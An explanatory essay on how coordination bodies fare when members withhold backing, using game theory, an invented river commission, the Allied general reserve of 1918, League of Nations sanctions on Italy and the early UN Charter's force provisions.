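# How coordination bodies fare when members do not back their mandate

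## What a coordination body needs from its members

In 1985 seven South Asian governments, including India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, founded the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC) to build trust and cooperate on technical matters. In 2006 they added freeing trade to its tasks. They kept a veto over every decision, did not commit to any common project and gave the secretariat no formal role in setting the agenda.

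SAARC is a coordination body, meaning a council, committee, secretariat, network or consortium that members create to align their actions and that depends on them to carry out its decisions. Wartime allies, chemical companies and nuclear power operators have also set up such bodies, and more recently so have governments and companies concerned with the safety of advanced AI. A body's mandate is the task and powers that its founding text gives it. Its backing is what members supply so that it can carry out the mandate, and a body with a broad mandate can have very little backing.

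Members can give up authority by delegating it or pooling it. They delegate when they give a decision or task to an agent, such as a commander or a secretariat, that can act without asking each member. They pool authority when they decide jointly under a rule that lets the others outvote any one of them. A consensus rule does not pool authority, because any member can block a decision. An agent may do less than its members want or pursue its own aims, so Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the giver can take back. A member that pools authority risks losing a vote on something it cares about.

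Governments can delegate powers to an organisation's staff without pooling authority, which means giving up their vetoes over decisions, and they can pool without delegating much. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) reports almost no correlation (0.02) between delegation and pooling scores for 72 organisations in 2010. In the International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, governments vote by simple majority on regulations and the budget, while the staff of about 300 mostly provides secretarial support. In the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take a member state to court, but governments keep their vetoes over final decisions. NATO scores 0.28 on delegation and zero on pooling, and SAARC scores zero on both.

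Usage of the term "delegation" varies a little. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, treat pooling as one kind of delegation, since even a government with a seat on a council is granting that council power to act. They also count non-binding powers, such as the power to issue advice. They exclude commitments in which a state promises to behave in a certain way but authorises no one to do anything. On their account, the annual summits of the G7 and G8 countries involve at most a minimal delegation, because the leaders give the group no authority before they meet.

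### What members can withhold

Suppose that the countries along a river set up a flood commission. The commission is invented, but its members could starve it in the same five ways as the members of any real one:

- Resources: a country promises two dredging ships and sends neither.
- Consent to be bound: a country joins, but reserves the right to ignore any timetable for opening the dams.
- Information: the country at the headwaters keeps its rainfall readings to itself.
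- Attendance: a minister stays away and sends a junior official who cannot agree to anything.
- Compliance: a country votes for the dam timetable and then opens its gates when it likes.

Some missing contributions are much easier to spot than others. Everyone notices when ships fail to arrive, but people may discover a missing rainfall reading only after a flood, or never.

Compliance is also a matter of degree. Peterson (2022), in *Understanding Intergovernmental Organizations and their Member States as Co-Participants*, lists seven ways a government can react to an instruction. It can comply at once, or comply while complaining. It can complain and delay in the hope that the instruction will change, or get what it wants outside the organisation. It can quietly disobey, evade the instruction by never getting round to it, or defy the organisation openly, perhaps by leaving. Only open defiance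 involves a clear refusal, so anyone who counts only public disputes will underestimate how often members withhold compliance.

An organisation usually has limited means of responding when its members do not back its mandate. It is a single body facing many members, who together own far more than it does. Peterson notes that an organisation with a small staff and budget may be able to do little more than praise and shame them.

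### Why some problems need more backing than others

How much this matters depends on the problem the members face. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show why. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to the habit of using one game, the prisoners' dilemma, to represent every cooperation problem. The three tables below use rankings from a textbook chapter by Aggarwal and Dupont, in *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*, with two of the river countries as players. In each cell, the first number is Upstream's ranking of the outcome and the second is Downstream's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

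The first case is the choice of a common standard. Each of the two countries would prefer its own zero mark for measuring the river's height, but they need a shared one because flood warnings are useless if the countries measure from different marks.

| Choosing a standard | Downstream uses mark A | Downstream uses mark B |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream uses mark A | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Upstream uses mark B | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

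Once both countries use the same mark, neither gains by switching, because a country that switches alone gets its worst outcome. The commission only has to announce a mark. The announced mark becomes a focal point, an option that each country picks because it expects the other to pick it. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, calls such arrangements self-enforcing because breaking ranks immediately harms the country that does it, even if no one retaliates. A commission with this sort of job needs its members to turn up and agree, and it needs very little money.

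Members that agree they need a common standard may still disagree over which one to adopt. Aggarwal and Dupont recount that during the Second World War, the United States and Britain agreed that the world needed a coordinated monetary system but fought over its details, each pressing its own plan. This difficulty largely disappears if neither side minds which standard they adopt.

In an assurance problem, each member will contribute if it expects enough others to, but not otherwise. Suppose two countries plan to build a flood wall, each building its own stretch, and half the wall would stop only small floods.

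| Building a wall | Downstream builds | Downstream holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream builds | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Upstream holds back | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries want the finished wall most, so neither is trying to cheat. But a country that builds alone has paid for a wall that does not hold, so a government that doubts its neighbour may prefer to wait. If we treat the rankings as amounts and let *p* be the probability Upstream assigns to Downstream building, then building is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to Upstream, and holding back is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Upstream should therefore build only if *p* is above one half.

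Here the commission can help by raising *p*. It can send inspectors to confirm that the other stretch is being built, or split the work into stages so that no member gets far ahead of the others. Both methods depend more on information from members than on power over them.

Aggarwal and Dupont think it rather unlikely that both players will hold back, because the joint outcome is so attractive. That seems right for two players, but it is less reassuring for a larger body. Suppose ten countries each have one stretch of a wall to build, and each thinks every other is 90% likely to build, independently of the rest. Each would then put the chance that all nine others build at about 39%, so with the same payoffs all ten would hold back, even though they trust each other fairly well.

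If the river mouth needs dredging, both countries get the lower water level no matter which one does the work. This is a free-riding problem, in which a member can benefit from others' contributions without contributing. Its payoff table is that of the prisoners' dilemma.

| Dredging the mouth | Downstream dredges | Downstream holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream dredges | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Upstream holds back | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

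Dredging differs from the wall only in that the top two rankings are swapped, so each country now likes best the outcome in which only the other does the work. The same arithmetic gives 1 + 2*p* for dredging and 2 + 2*p* for holding back. Holding back is ahead by one whatever the value of *p*, so reassurance does not help, because Upstream has no reason to dredge even if it is certain that Downstream will.

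Changing the payoffs might help. The commission could fine a country that holds back, or reserve some other benefit for those that pay. Aggarwal and Dupont give two real cases. The International Monetary Fund lends to countries that follow its policy advice, and the World Trade Organization can authorise retaliation against a member that breaks its rules.

Repetition can also help keep countries contributing. If the river silts up every year and one failure to dredge would end all joint dredging for good, each country does better with these numbers to keep contributing as long as it values next year at least half as much as this one. Stein doubts that this applies to relations between states, where the stakes are often high and a government may fear for its survival. It seems more plausible for dredging than for war.

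But a fine only works if the members have agreed to pay it and somebody monitors the dredging. A body facing a free-riding problem therefore needs more backing from its members than one choosing a standard, even though each member has a reason to withhold it. This may be part of why Martin, in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, expects multilateral arrangements to suit coordination problems but to work poorly where members are tempted to cheat.

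Members do not all rank outcomes alike, and one member's strong commitment can make it easier for the rest to hold back. During the Cold War, the Western allies ran a committee, known as COCOM, to restrict technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Aggarwal and Dupont report Martin's view that the United States preferred to restrict its exports whatever the others did, which left European governments free to make some sales without upsetting the balance of power. The United States then had to persuade them to participate fully.

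It is also hard to know which payoff table applies. Fearon (1998) complains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that most of the work in such explanations goes into arguing about what the parties prefer. The wall and the dredging differ by a single swap in each country's private ranking of outcomes, and a government that would most like to free ride has good reason to claim that it is only waiting for the others.

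### Deciding, carrying out, and lingering on

Fearon has a deeper objection to sorting problems into separate games. He argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation begins with bargaining over which of many possible deals to adopt, and that most then need someone to enforce the deal. The flood commission, for example, would have to settle who dredges how much before anyone could shirk. It therefore seems best to read the tables as describing parts of a problem, since a single body may face several of them in turn.

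Fearon's two stages correspond to two kinds of failure. In the first, the members never agree on what to do. Under a consensus rule, a single holdout is enough to cause this. In the second, the members agree but then do not supply what they agreed to. In 1918, for example, the Allied governments approved a general reserve, but their army commanders would not provide the troops for it.

Conditions that make an agreement easier to enforce can also make it harder to reach. If the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time, the threat of future retaliation makes a bargain easier to enforce. But the terms will also last longer, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones, which in Fearon's model can delay agreement. The members of a durable body with regular meetings could therefore be more reliable but also more stubborn.

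Failure to carry out decisions can also spread. Peterson observes that when many weak members or a few major ones evade their instructions, the rest lose confidence that those still cooperating can reach the goal. In the flood wall example, *p* falls as each country watches its neighbours. After several decisions come to nothing, members might reasonably stop making them.

A body can also survive while mostly inactive. It keeps its name, office and calendar of meetings, but it decides little and nobody bothers to defy it. Hooghe and Marks quote a commentator who wrote in 2006 that SAARC's secretariat "hardly exercises even the modest role assigned to it by the Charter", which would put SAARC close to this state. That is one person's judgement, and the zero scores do not confirm it, because they measure formal rules and a body with weak rules may still be busy. Why members keep such a body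 going is less clear. It may take little money or effort, and closing it may require the unanimous consent they could not reach on anything else.

### Whether design matters

People who want a coordination body to work tend to think about its design, such as how it votes, what it may inspect, and what happens to a member that does not pay. One device is the earmarked contribution, a named resource that a member commits before the body needs it. Design may change what members do, or it may only record what they were already willing to do.

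Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how much institutions help states cooperate. Hawkins and colleagues describe neo-realists as doubting that institutions make much difference, and neo-liberal institutionalists as holding that they can and do help. Even Keohane and Martin, writing as institutionalists in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, expect cooperation only where states have significant interests in common. The two camps disagree about cases where members share an interest but might still hold back. Neither thinks a well-designed charter can get governments to do something that none of them wants.

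The tables suggest that the importance of a coordination body's design depends on the problem. When members are choosing a standard, design matters little once they have agreed. For the flood wall it could matter a great deal, since good inspections might lead ten hesitant governments to build without changing what any of them wants. For the dredging it matters only if the members accept penalties in advance, which depends on their commitment. Formal models of stable coalitions extend this analysis to which members would stay in an agreement they are free to leave.

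A high rate of compliance does not show that a coordination body has changed what its members do. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which parties pursuing their own interests without regard for others happen to help them reach their goals. A body that asked its members only for what they were going to do anyway would have perfect compliance and no effect. Strict rules are also weak evidence, because governments choose which rules to accept, and those already willing to act may be the ones that accept strict rules. Better evidence comes from cases in which the same members, wanting much the same things, did under one design what they had refused to do under another.

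## The Allied general reserve of 1918

The Allied armies of 1918 look like such a case. On 2 March, Field Marshal Douglas Haig, who commanded the British army in France, refused to set aside six or seven divisions (about 15,000 men each, by his count) for a common reserve that his own prime minister had agreed to create. A German attack then nearly split the British from the French, and on 3 April the British government gave a French general, Ferdinand Foch, the strategic direction of Haig's army. Because the rules and the circumstances changed within days of each other, it is hard to tell which of them changed what the Allies did.

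### A council that could only recommend

For the first three years of the war, no common authority directed the Allied armies. In the autumn of 1917, the Italians suffered a crushing defeat at Caporetto. On 7 November, ministers from Britain, France and Italy met at Rapallo, Italy, and founded the Supreme War Council, which the United States soon joined.

The founders wanted different things from it. McCrae (2014), in *'Ambushed by Victory'*, lists the motives historians have suggested. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, wanted to get round the advice of his chief of staff, Sir William Robertson. The French president hoped to make the British hold more of the front line. Italy wanted military help, and the Americans wanted a unified command.

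The Department of the Army's *United States Army in the World War, 1917-1919* (1948) reprints the scheme that founded the Supreme War Council. Each country's prime minister and one other minister were to meet at least once a month. The Council was to "watch over the general conduct of the war", prepare recommendations for the governments and check whether they carried them out. The third clause left the army commands responsible to their own governments, so Haig answered to London, not the Council. Lloyd George refused to let the Council sit in Paris because he wanted it to be, and to appear, independent, and the French settled for Versailles.

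Each country also appointed a permanent military representative. Britain sent General Henry Wilson, France sent Foch and then General Maxime Weygand, Italy sent General Luigi Cadorna and the United States sent General Tasker Bliss. Their governments and army staffs had to show them all proposals and documents about the conduct of the war. The four could compare every front and recommend a policy for the whole alliance, but they could not order troops to move.

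Even their right to give advice was disputed. McCrae describes how the British Army Council, which ran the army, insisted that Wilson give no advice without its permission. The cabinet upheld the Army Council's authority over him but left him "unfettered discretion as to the advice he offered". President Woodrow Wilson feared losing his diplomatic independence and sent no politician. He had a diplomat, Arthur Frazier, sit in on the meetings instead. Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister, called Frazier "an ear but not a mouth".

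### Thirty divisions on paper

Russia's collapse freed German troops for the west, and the Allies expected an attack before the Americans could arrive in strength. On 23 January 1918 the military representatives resolved that a general reserve, troops that could go to whichever army needed them, was "imperative". The Council took up the proposal at a session from 30 January to 2 February.

The commanders' reports to that session were bleak. Haig warned that heavy fighting could cut his 57 divisions to about 35 by the end of October, even if he received American units worth another eight. General Philippe Pétain, the French commander-in-chief, expected normal losses alone to force him to break up 25 divisions between April and October, leaving him with about 75. According to the minutes, Pétain also described an alternative to the reserve before the Council created it, saying that he would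 have an army ready to support Haig in an emergency and knew Haig would do the same for him.

The Council nevertheless set up an executive committee, usually called the Executive War Board, with Foch in the chair and Wilson, Cadorna and Bliss as members. The Board could fix the size of the reserve, decide how many divisions each army had to contribute, choose where to station them and order them into battle. In a cable to Washington, *Tasker Howard Bliss to Henry P. McCain*, Bliss (1918) reported that the Council had agreed unanimously and that Haig and Robertson had concurred. The Americans had proposed a single commander for the reserve, but the other governments and their generals rejected the idea.

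On 6 February the Board asked for about 30 divisions, a seventh of the British, French and Italian total. It called this a minimum because generals usually kept a larger share in reserve.

| Where the divisions would wait | British | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| British front | 6 or 7 | 0 | 0 |
| French front | 0 | 9 or 10 | 0 |
| Italian front | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 9 or 10 | 13 or 14 | 7 |

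Most of the earmarked divisions would stay behind their own army's front, and their own commander would go on training and disciplining them, but only the Board could move them. The Board was therefore asking Haig to give up control of six or seven divisions in France that would remain close to his trenches until it sent them elsewhere.

### A private arrangement

By 19 February Pétain had agreed to provide eight divisions, and General Armando Diaz, the Italian commander, six. Those figures come from an article by Bliss, which a New Zealand newspaper summarised in *War History* (1923). Haig refused on 2 March. He wrote that a German offensive appeared imminent and he had already placed all his troops to meet it. If he earmarked six or seven divisions, "the whole of my plans and dispositions would have to be remodelled". He added that he had his own arrangement with Pétain for mutual help.

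According to Elizabeth Greenhalgh's *1918: German offensives*, if the Germans attacked the British Fifth Army, the French Third Army would come to its aid with five infantry divisions, a cavalry corps and heavy artillery. The Third Army could relieve British units, lend them troops, form a second line behind them or counter-attack. Staff officers settled transport and supplies on 21 February, and the next day they agreed on similar British help for the French.

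Greenhalgh believes Haig and Pétain made this arrangement only to avoid dealing with the Council and supplying divisions for its reserve. The dates support her suspicion of Pétain. Bliss thought Pétain had promised the Board eight divisions, but two days later Pétain's staff was completing the plan with Haig's.

Both men had good reasons to prefer it. They were short of troops, and each was responsible to his own government for his own stretch of front. A promise to his neighbour also left each man free to judge, when the time came, how many troops he could spare. He could not use a division earmarked for the Board until four generals at Versailles released it.

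Bliss thought each commander had assumed that the main attack would fall on his own army. This does not quite fit Greenhalgh's report that, just before the attack, Haig's head of intelligence expected the main blow to fall on the French, while Pétain's expected it to fall on the British. But a commander might still be unwilling to risk his army on such a forecast.

A government determined to have the reserve could have ordered its commander to supply the troops. The British had even replaced Robertson as chief of staff with Henry Wilson, one of the three generals who had signed the original proposal. But when the Council met in London on 14 March, Lloyd George said it would be very difficult for Haig to spare the divisions, given the German concentration against him. Clemenceau said the principle of a reserve was not being abandoned, but withdrawing divisions was impossible for the moment.

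The Council decided to start the reserve with the British and French divisions in Italy, a British division that had just left there and some Italian divisions, whose number the Board would set. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)*, Lansing informed the allies that the American government gave these resolutions its "entire approval". Bliss was more skeptical, remarking that the Council was relying on the Italians, who expected an attack themselves, to do cheerfully what the British and French had declined to do. Four generals went to Italy to ask the Italians, and returned on the night of 20 March to report that they had failed to agree.

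### Where to make a stand

The Germans attacked the next morning on a front of 103 kilometres. They had more than twice as many men and guns as the two British armies facing them, and by the end of 23 March they had advanced about 26 kilometres.

Haig asked Pétain for help on 22 March, and three French divisions reached him by that afternoon. According to Greenhalgh, seven more arrived on the 23rd and eight on the 25th, although some came without their guns. The original plan provided for five infantry divisions. Haig received 18 divisions in four days, before anyone had authority over both him and Pétain.

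Haig and Pétain could not agree on where to make a stand, and nobody below their two governments could settle the matter. Haig wanted twenty French divisions around Amiens, a rail centre behind the British front. Pétain would extend his line only as far as Péronne, and only if the British held their ground north of it. Haig was thinking of falling back towards the Channel ports, which would have separated the two armies.

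Most of those who later described these days had a reputation to defend. Haig claimed that Pétain told him he had orders to cover Paris rather than keep contact with the British. Haig also claimed that he then telegraphed London to ask for a minister. Greenhalgh judges both claims false. But Foch's wife wrote in her diary on the night of 26 March that Pétain was saying his army had to cover Paris, so Haig may have exaggerated a real worry.

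The argument continued in the newspapers after the war. *Diaries, AWM38 3DRL 606/251/1*, from the papers of the Australian war historian Bean, includes a cutting in which the writer claimed that the French moved only after Foch took charge. His critic, Robert Duché, said that 42 French divisions had come to help by 3 April. The daily arrivals support Duché on the main point, because so many divisions arrived before Foch was appointed.

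### Doullens and Beauvais

On 26 March the British and French leaders met at Doullens, north of Amiens. Lord Milner, whom Lloyd George had sent with full powers to act for the British government, suggested putting Foch in general control. The two governments then signed a resolution that, according to *War History*, made Foch responsible for "co-ordinating the action" of the Allied forces in the west.

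Bliss thought this fell well short of command. Foch could only consult and advise, and he lost precious time going between headquarters to persuade generals to do what he should have been able to order. Foch soon asked for greater powers. On 3 April, at Beauvais, the British and French governments, now joined by the Americans, agreed on the text in *Ferdinand Foch's Appointment as Allied Supreme Commander, 3 April 1918*.

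| | Executive War Board, 2 February | Doullens, 26 March | Beauvais, 3 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received authority | Four generals, with Foch in the chair | Foch | Foch |
| Task | Form and use a general reserve | Coordinate the armies on the western front | Coordinate those armies and direct their strategy |
| Power over troops | Set each army's share and order its movement, in consultation with the commanders | Consult and advise, in Bliss's reading | "All the powers necessary" for coordination |
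| What national commanders kept | Training and discipline of the reserve until it moved | Command of their armies | Tactical direction of their armies |
| Right of appeal | Any member of the Board, to the Supreme War Council | None | Any national commander, to his own government, if he thought an order endangered his army |

The February rules were in one way stricter on commanders than the Beauvais agreement, since they gave no right of appeal. Haig still refused by letter, and his government backed him. The Beauvais agreement formally allowed commanders to appeal but made it harder for them to refuse an order. A commander who disliked an order could no longer treat it as a request, and had to either obey it or argue to his government that it put his army in danger.

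The right of appeal probably also made the agreement easier for the governments to accept, because each could still step in if it thought Foch was about to sacrifice its army. Lloyd George told the Council in early May that this right was "a very important reservation", as Frazier reported in *The Diplomatic Liaison Officer with the Supreme War Council (Frazier) to the Secretary of State* (1918). In Hawkins and colleagues' terms, the Beauvais agreement was a conditional grant of authority, with the condition written into the text.

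Foch used his new authority within days. On 7 April he ordered Pétain to send four infantry and three cavalry divisions west of Amiens, where they could help the British or return to the French. That left 46 French and three American divisions to hold the line from the river Oise to Switzerland, with twelve more in reserve. This was a much greater risk to the French front than the Board had asked Pétain to take in February.

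### Why the reserve failed

Bliss's explanation was that no one controlled an Allied reserve before the battle began. He called Foch's plan the only one that could have assured prompt help. Bliss had sat on the Board himself, so he was defending his own work, but he was right that it had no troops to command. On paper, the Board could already decide how many troops each army had to contribute, but the governments would not make their commanders supply them. Stronger wording in February might only have led to a more open refusal.

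Haig and Pétain would have answered that they had no divisions to spare. Lloyd George had doubted this in January, when he told the Council that the Allies were running smaller risks in the west than the Germans had run there earlier in the war. The French did find troops once the fighting started, and the arrivals Greenhalgh lists total 32 divisions by 28 March. Pétain could send them because he then knew where the Germans had attacked, and he released two more from Champagne only when prisoners' statements showed that the threat there was a feint. But Foch also planned to wait until the crisis of the battle had made the need obvious before moving the earmarked divisions to another front. The shortage of men was therefore a weak reason for refusing to earmark them, though it did justify concern about who would decide when they moved.

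The Board probably could not have decided quickly enough. It had to consult the commanders, and any of its members could appeal to a Council of prime ministers that normally met once a month. The Council also had to designate who would pass on the order for each movement of the reserve. The arrangement between Haig and Pétain brought the first French divisions to the battle by the second afternoon, and four generals at Versailles would have struggled to match that. The Board might have made better use of the troops, since Foch wanted the reserve for a counter-attack as well as for filling gaps. The single commander that the Americans had proposed would have removed much of the delay.

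Alternatively, the commanders may have obeyed Foch because they were close to defeat, and the wording of his appointment may have mattered little. The best evidence for this is the week after Doullens, when Foch had no power of command but insisted that the armies give up no more ground, and Pétain's plans for a further withdrawal lapsed. Haig's interests had also changed. In early March a common reserve could have taken divisions from him, but by 26 March he badly needed French ones, and Foch was eager to send them.

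Foch was not always obeyed that week, however. General Marie-Émile Fayolle, who commanded the French armies beside the British, complained that Foch told him to protect Amiens first and Noyon second, while Pétain telephoned to tell him the reverse. The Beauvais agreement gave Foch the authority to settle such disputes. The crisis seems to have led the governments to accept a commander at all, but it was apparently the agreement's wording that let him give Pétain an order on 7 April instead of arguing with him.

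Unified command did not stop the Germans by itself. They halted their first offensive on 5 April partly because they had outrun their supplies, and four days later they broke through the British front again in Flanders. Griffiths argues in *Alliance at Armageddon* (1971) that people have greatly exaggerated the importance of Foch's appointment because he happened to be in command when the war ended, and that this mistake is part of the reason NATO has an integrated command.

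Historians also disagree about the Council itself. Griffiths thinks political limits and the opposition of the field commanders kept it marginal. DiDomenico (2017), in *The Rise and Fall of a Coalition*, accepts that it could not direct operations but argues that it prepared the way for Foch and then helped find the ships and men he needed. McCrae goes further and credits it with a common strategy for 1919, which the armistice made unnecessary.

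The tasks required different things of the members, which helps to reconcile these judgements. The governments that had withheld divisions from the Board were willing to bargain over shipping and munitions through the Council's committees. The British and Americans, for example, informally traded ships for troops, so each could get something in return. Even so, the committees lacked information. McCrae found that American officials failed to send official projections of their needs for 1919, largely because their own military administration was disorganised, and that the British grew suspicious of them.

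Italy's position in May 1918 suggests that governments took the differences between the Doullens and Beauvais terms seriously. Vittorio Orlando, the Italian prime minister, accepted the Beauvais terms for Italian troops fighting in France. On Italy's own front he would accept only coordination on the Doullens terms, even though deserters were warning of an Austrian offensive. He told the Council that he would favour Foch as supreme commander in Italy too once British, French and American armies were fighting beside the Italians there as they were in France.

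## Collective security in the League of Nations and the early United Nations

The Supreme War Council coordinated armies that were already fighting. In 1920 the governments that had won the First World War founded the League of Nations to prevent another war. The League relied on collective security, in which members promise to act together against any state that attacks one of them. The promise is hard to keep because most members are in no danger themselves when another is attacked, whereas the governments that accepted Foch as commander in 1918 were afraid of losing the war within weeks.

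### Article 16 and the right to judge

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, required members to take serious disputes to arbitration or to the League's Council before fighting. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of this rule had committed an act of war against all the others, who had to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it at once. The Council, on which the great powers had permanent seats, would also recommend what military forces each government should contribute, but governments did not have to follow its advice.

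Even the promise to cut off trade soon worried governments. The United States had refused to join the League, so American merchants could take over any business that members gave up, and a blockade might lead to clashes with American ships. In October 1921 the League's Assembly, in which every member had a vote, adopted resolutions on how to apply Article 16. Under the resolutions, an attack on one member did not automatically put the others at war, and each member had a duty "to decide for itself whether a breach of the Covenant has been committed". The Council could offer an opinion and propose a starting date for sanctions, but some members could delay theirs if this helped the common plan or limited their losses.

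The Assembly had intended these resolutions as a temporary guide until members amended Article 16. Too few governments ratified the amendments, so the guide stayed in use.

The League's 1921 resolutions left the duty to impose sanctions in place but let each member decide whether it applied. This created an assurance problem, because a government that expected its neighbours to find no breach had good reason to find none either, since it would otherwise lose trade for nothing. A stricter reading might have changed little, though, because the League could not force a parliament to pass sanctions it did not want.

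### Sanctions on Italy

On 3 October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League. Italy sat on the Council, where most decisions needed unanimity, but each member had the right to judge for itself whether the Covenant had been breached. On 7 October the Council's president asked the members for their individual opinions, so there was no collective decision for Italy to block. All except Italy agreed that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. In the Assembly, 50 of the 54 members took the same view. Austria, Hungary and Albania, which all had close ties to Italy, dissented.

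The members then formed a Coordination Committee open to every League member except Italy and Ethiopia. It was formally a conference of governments, so it issued proposals that each government had to enact under its own laws. A smaller Committee of Eighteen did the detailed work. Its members included Britain, France and the Soviet Union, along with smaller trading partners of Italy such as Romania and Yugoslavia.

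By 19 October the committees had agreed on five proposals:

- Governments would stop selling arms to Italy and allow sales to Ethiopia.
- They would refuse loans and credit to Italy.
- They would stop importing Italian goods, apart from gold, silver and printed matter.
- They would stop exporting certain goods to Italy, including transport animals, rubber, tin, nickel, aluminium, iron ore and scrap iron.
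- They would help members that lost trade because of the sanctions.

The trade measures began on 18 November. About fifty governments accepted the arms embargo, and slightly fewer accepted the bans on trade. The participants had been buying roughly two-thirds of Italy's exports. Because some had much more to lose than others, the committee promised to share the losses. Yugoslavia, for example, had sold about a fifth of its exports to Italy.

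The list of banned exports included iron ore but not steel, coal or oil. The committee had chosen goods whose supply its members largely controlled, because Italy could buy the others from the United States or Germany. On 2 November the Canadian delegate, Walter Riddell, proposed adding oil, coal, iron and steel. The Committee of Eighteen agreed in principle but would impose the ban only if enough suppliers took part to make it effective. Countries that supplied about three-quarters of Italy's oil soon said they were willing to take part, but the Canadian government publicly disowned Riddell's proposal in December.

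The League left oil out of its sanctions on Italy only partly because of outside suppliers. Pierre Laval, the French prime minister, wanted Italy as an ally against Germany. British ministers feared that Mussolini would respond to an oil embargo by attacking the British fleet, and they doubted that France would help quickly. Britain also kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships because closing it could have led to war.

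The Committee of Eighteen had planned to discuss oil in late November, but Laval had the meeting postponed until 12 December. A few days before it met, he and the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, drew up a peace plan in Paris. Italy would receive parts of northern and eastern Ethiopia outright and economic control over a large area in the south. Ethiopia would get an outlet to the sea. French newspapers published the plan almost immediately, and public outcry in Britain forced Hoare to resign on 18 December.

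The Hoare-Laval plan was abandoned, but it weakened the sanctions. Smaller members had accepted losses on the assumption that Britain and France would maintain the sanctions, but the two governments had then offered Italy much of what it wanted. The Committee of Eighteen postponed the oil embargo and in January 1936 asked experts to study it. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on 5 May. In early July the Assembly called for an end to sanctions, and governments lifted them on 15 July.

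### Would an oil embargo have worked?

Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later wrote that Mussolini told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him to leave Ethiopia within a week. Mussolini was describing a danger he had already escaped, and the League's experts thought an embargo would take far longer than a week to work. Even so, people often cite his remark as evidence that it would have succeeded.

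The experts reported on 12 February 1936 that Italy's stocks, together with the oil already on its way, would last about three to three and a half months. They assumed that all the governments imposing sanctions would join the embargo and that the United States would sell no more to Italy than it had before 1935. They thought that if American sales were unrestricted, the embargo would only make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to buy.

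The United States supplied about 6% of Italy's oil imports in 1934 and about 18% in the last quarter of 1935. To replace the three-quarters of imports that came from countries willing to join an embargo, American companies would have had to sell Italy more than ten times as much oil as in 1934. The United States produced more than half of the world's oil, so the companies could have found enough, but it is less clear that they could have found the tankers to carry it or that Italy could have paid for it.

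The American government banned arms sales to both sides, and in November the secretary of state, Cordell Hull, asked companies not to sell more than their normal amounts of oil and other war materials. But he had no legal power to stop them, and Congress did not give him any when it renewed the neutrality law in February 1936. American officials could also point out that the League had no oil embargo for them to support. The League and the United States each had a reason to wait for the other, and the Hoare–Laval plan probably made waiting seem wiser to American officials.

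The timing mattered too. If Italy's stocks were about the same in December as in February, they would have run out by late March under an embargo that began on 12 December, well before Addis Ababa fell. If the embargo had begun when the experts reported, they would have lasted until the second half of May, after the war was over. So an early embargo might have stopped Italy, provided that American companies held back and Mussolini did not start a wider war. Of these conditions, the sanctioning governments could control only the date.

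### Forces promised in advance

The governments that founded the United Nations in 1945 wanted to avoid having to collect contributions after an attack had begun. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and thirty-ninth meeting* (1947), Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, blamed the world war on the failure to resist Germany and Japan in time, and presented Article 43 of the UN Charter as the remedy. Two days earlier, the American representative had similarly criticised the League's reliance on individual action by its members.

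The Charter gave the main responsibility for peace to the Security Council. It then had eleven members, five of them permanent: China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Any permanent member could veto a decision on a matter of substance. Levin (2024), in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, explains how these articles were supposed to give the Council forces of its own:

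| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 43 | Members undertake to make forces, assistance and facilities available to the Council, under special agreements |
| 44 | A member outside the Council may take part in decisions about using its own troops |
| 45 | Members keep air force contingents immediately available for urgent action |
| 46 | The Council plans the use of force with the help of a Military Staff Committee |
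| 47 | The five permanent members' chiefs of staff, or their representatives, form that committee and direct the forces under the Council |

The UN Charter empowered the Security Council to decide that an attack had occurred and to require members to respond, whereas the League's Covenant had left each member to judge for itself. Members were also to earmark forces before a crisis, much as the Executive War Board had asked Haig and Pétain to do in 1918.

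Canada was responsible for Article 44 of the UN Charter, which, according to the United Nations' account of the drafting, gives members outside the Security Council a vote on the use of their troops. A Dutch delegate called the principle "no military action without representation". The Philippines proposed that every member's chief of staff should sit on the Military Staff Committee, but the drafters refused because they wanted a group small enough to make military decisions.

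Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members promised to contribute armed forces but left the amount until later. Special agreements between the Security Council and the members would set the numbers, types, readiness and location of the forces, and were to be negotiated "as soon as possible". Each signatory would then have to ratify its agreement under its own constitution.

Deferring the decision about forces had advantages in 1945. The founders could finish the Charter without first arguing about the size of every army, and a government could join without asking its parliament to approve a particular number of divisions. Members could also fit the forces to postwar conditions, which nobody could foresee.

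But the Charter set no default contribution if the negotiations failed, and no deadline for finishing them. A member that never signed an agreement did not have to provide any troops under Article 43, and it would be hard to accuse it of breaking its word. A government that wanted to keep its forces to itself could support the principle and never agree on the details.

### The Military Staff Committee

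The Military Staff Committee first met in London on 3 February 1946. Less than two weeks later the Security Council asked it to study Article 43. The Committee decided to agree on general principles first and to wait for the Council's approval before going further. This meant that a single dispute over principles could stop the rest of its work.

The Committee reported on 30 April 1947, the deadline the Council had set. The five delegations had agreed on 25 of the report's 41 articles and disagreed on the other 16. The United Nations reprinted the report in its yearbook for 1946–47.

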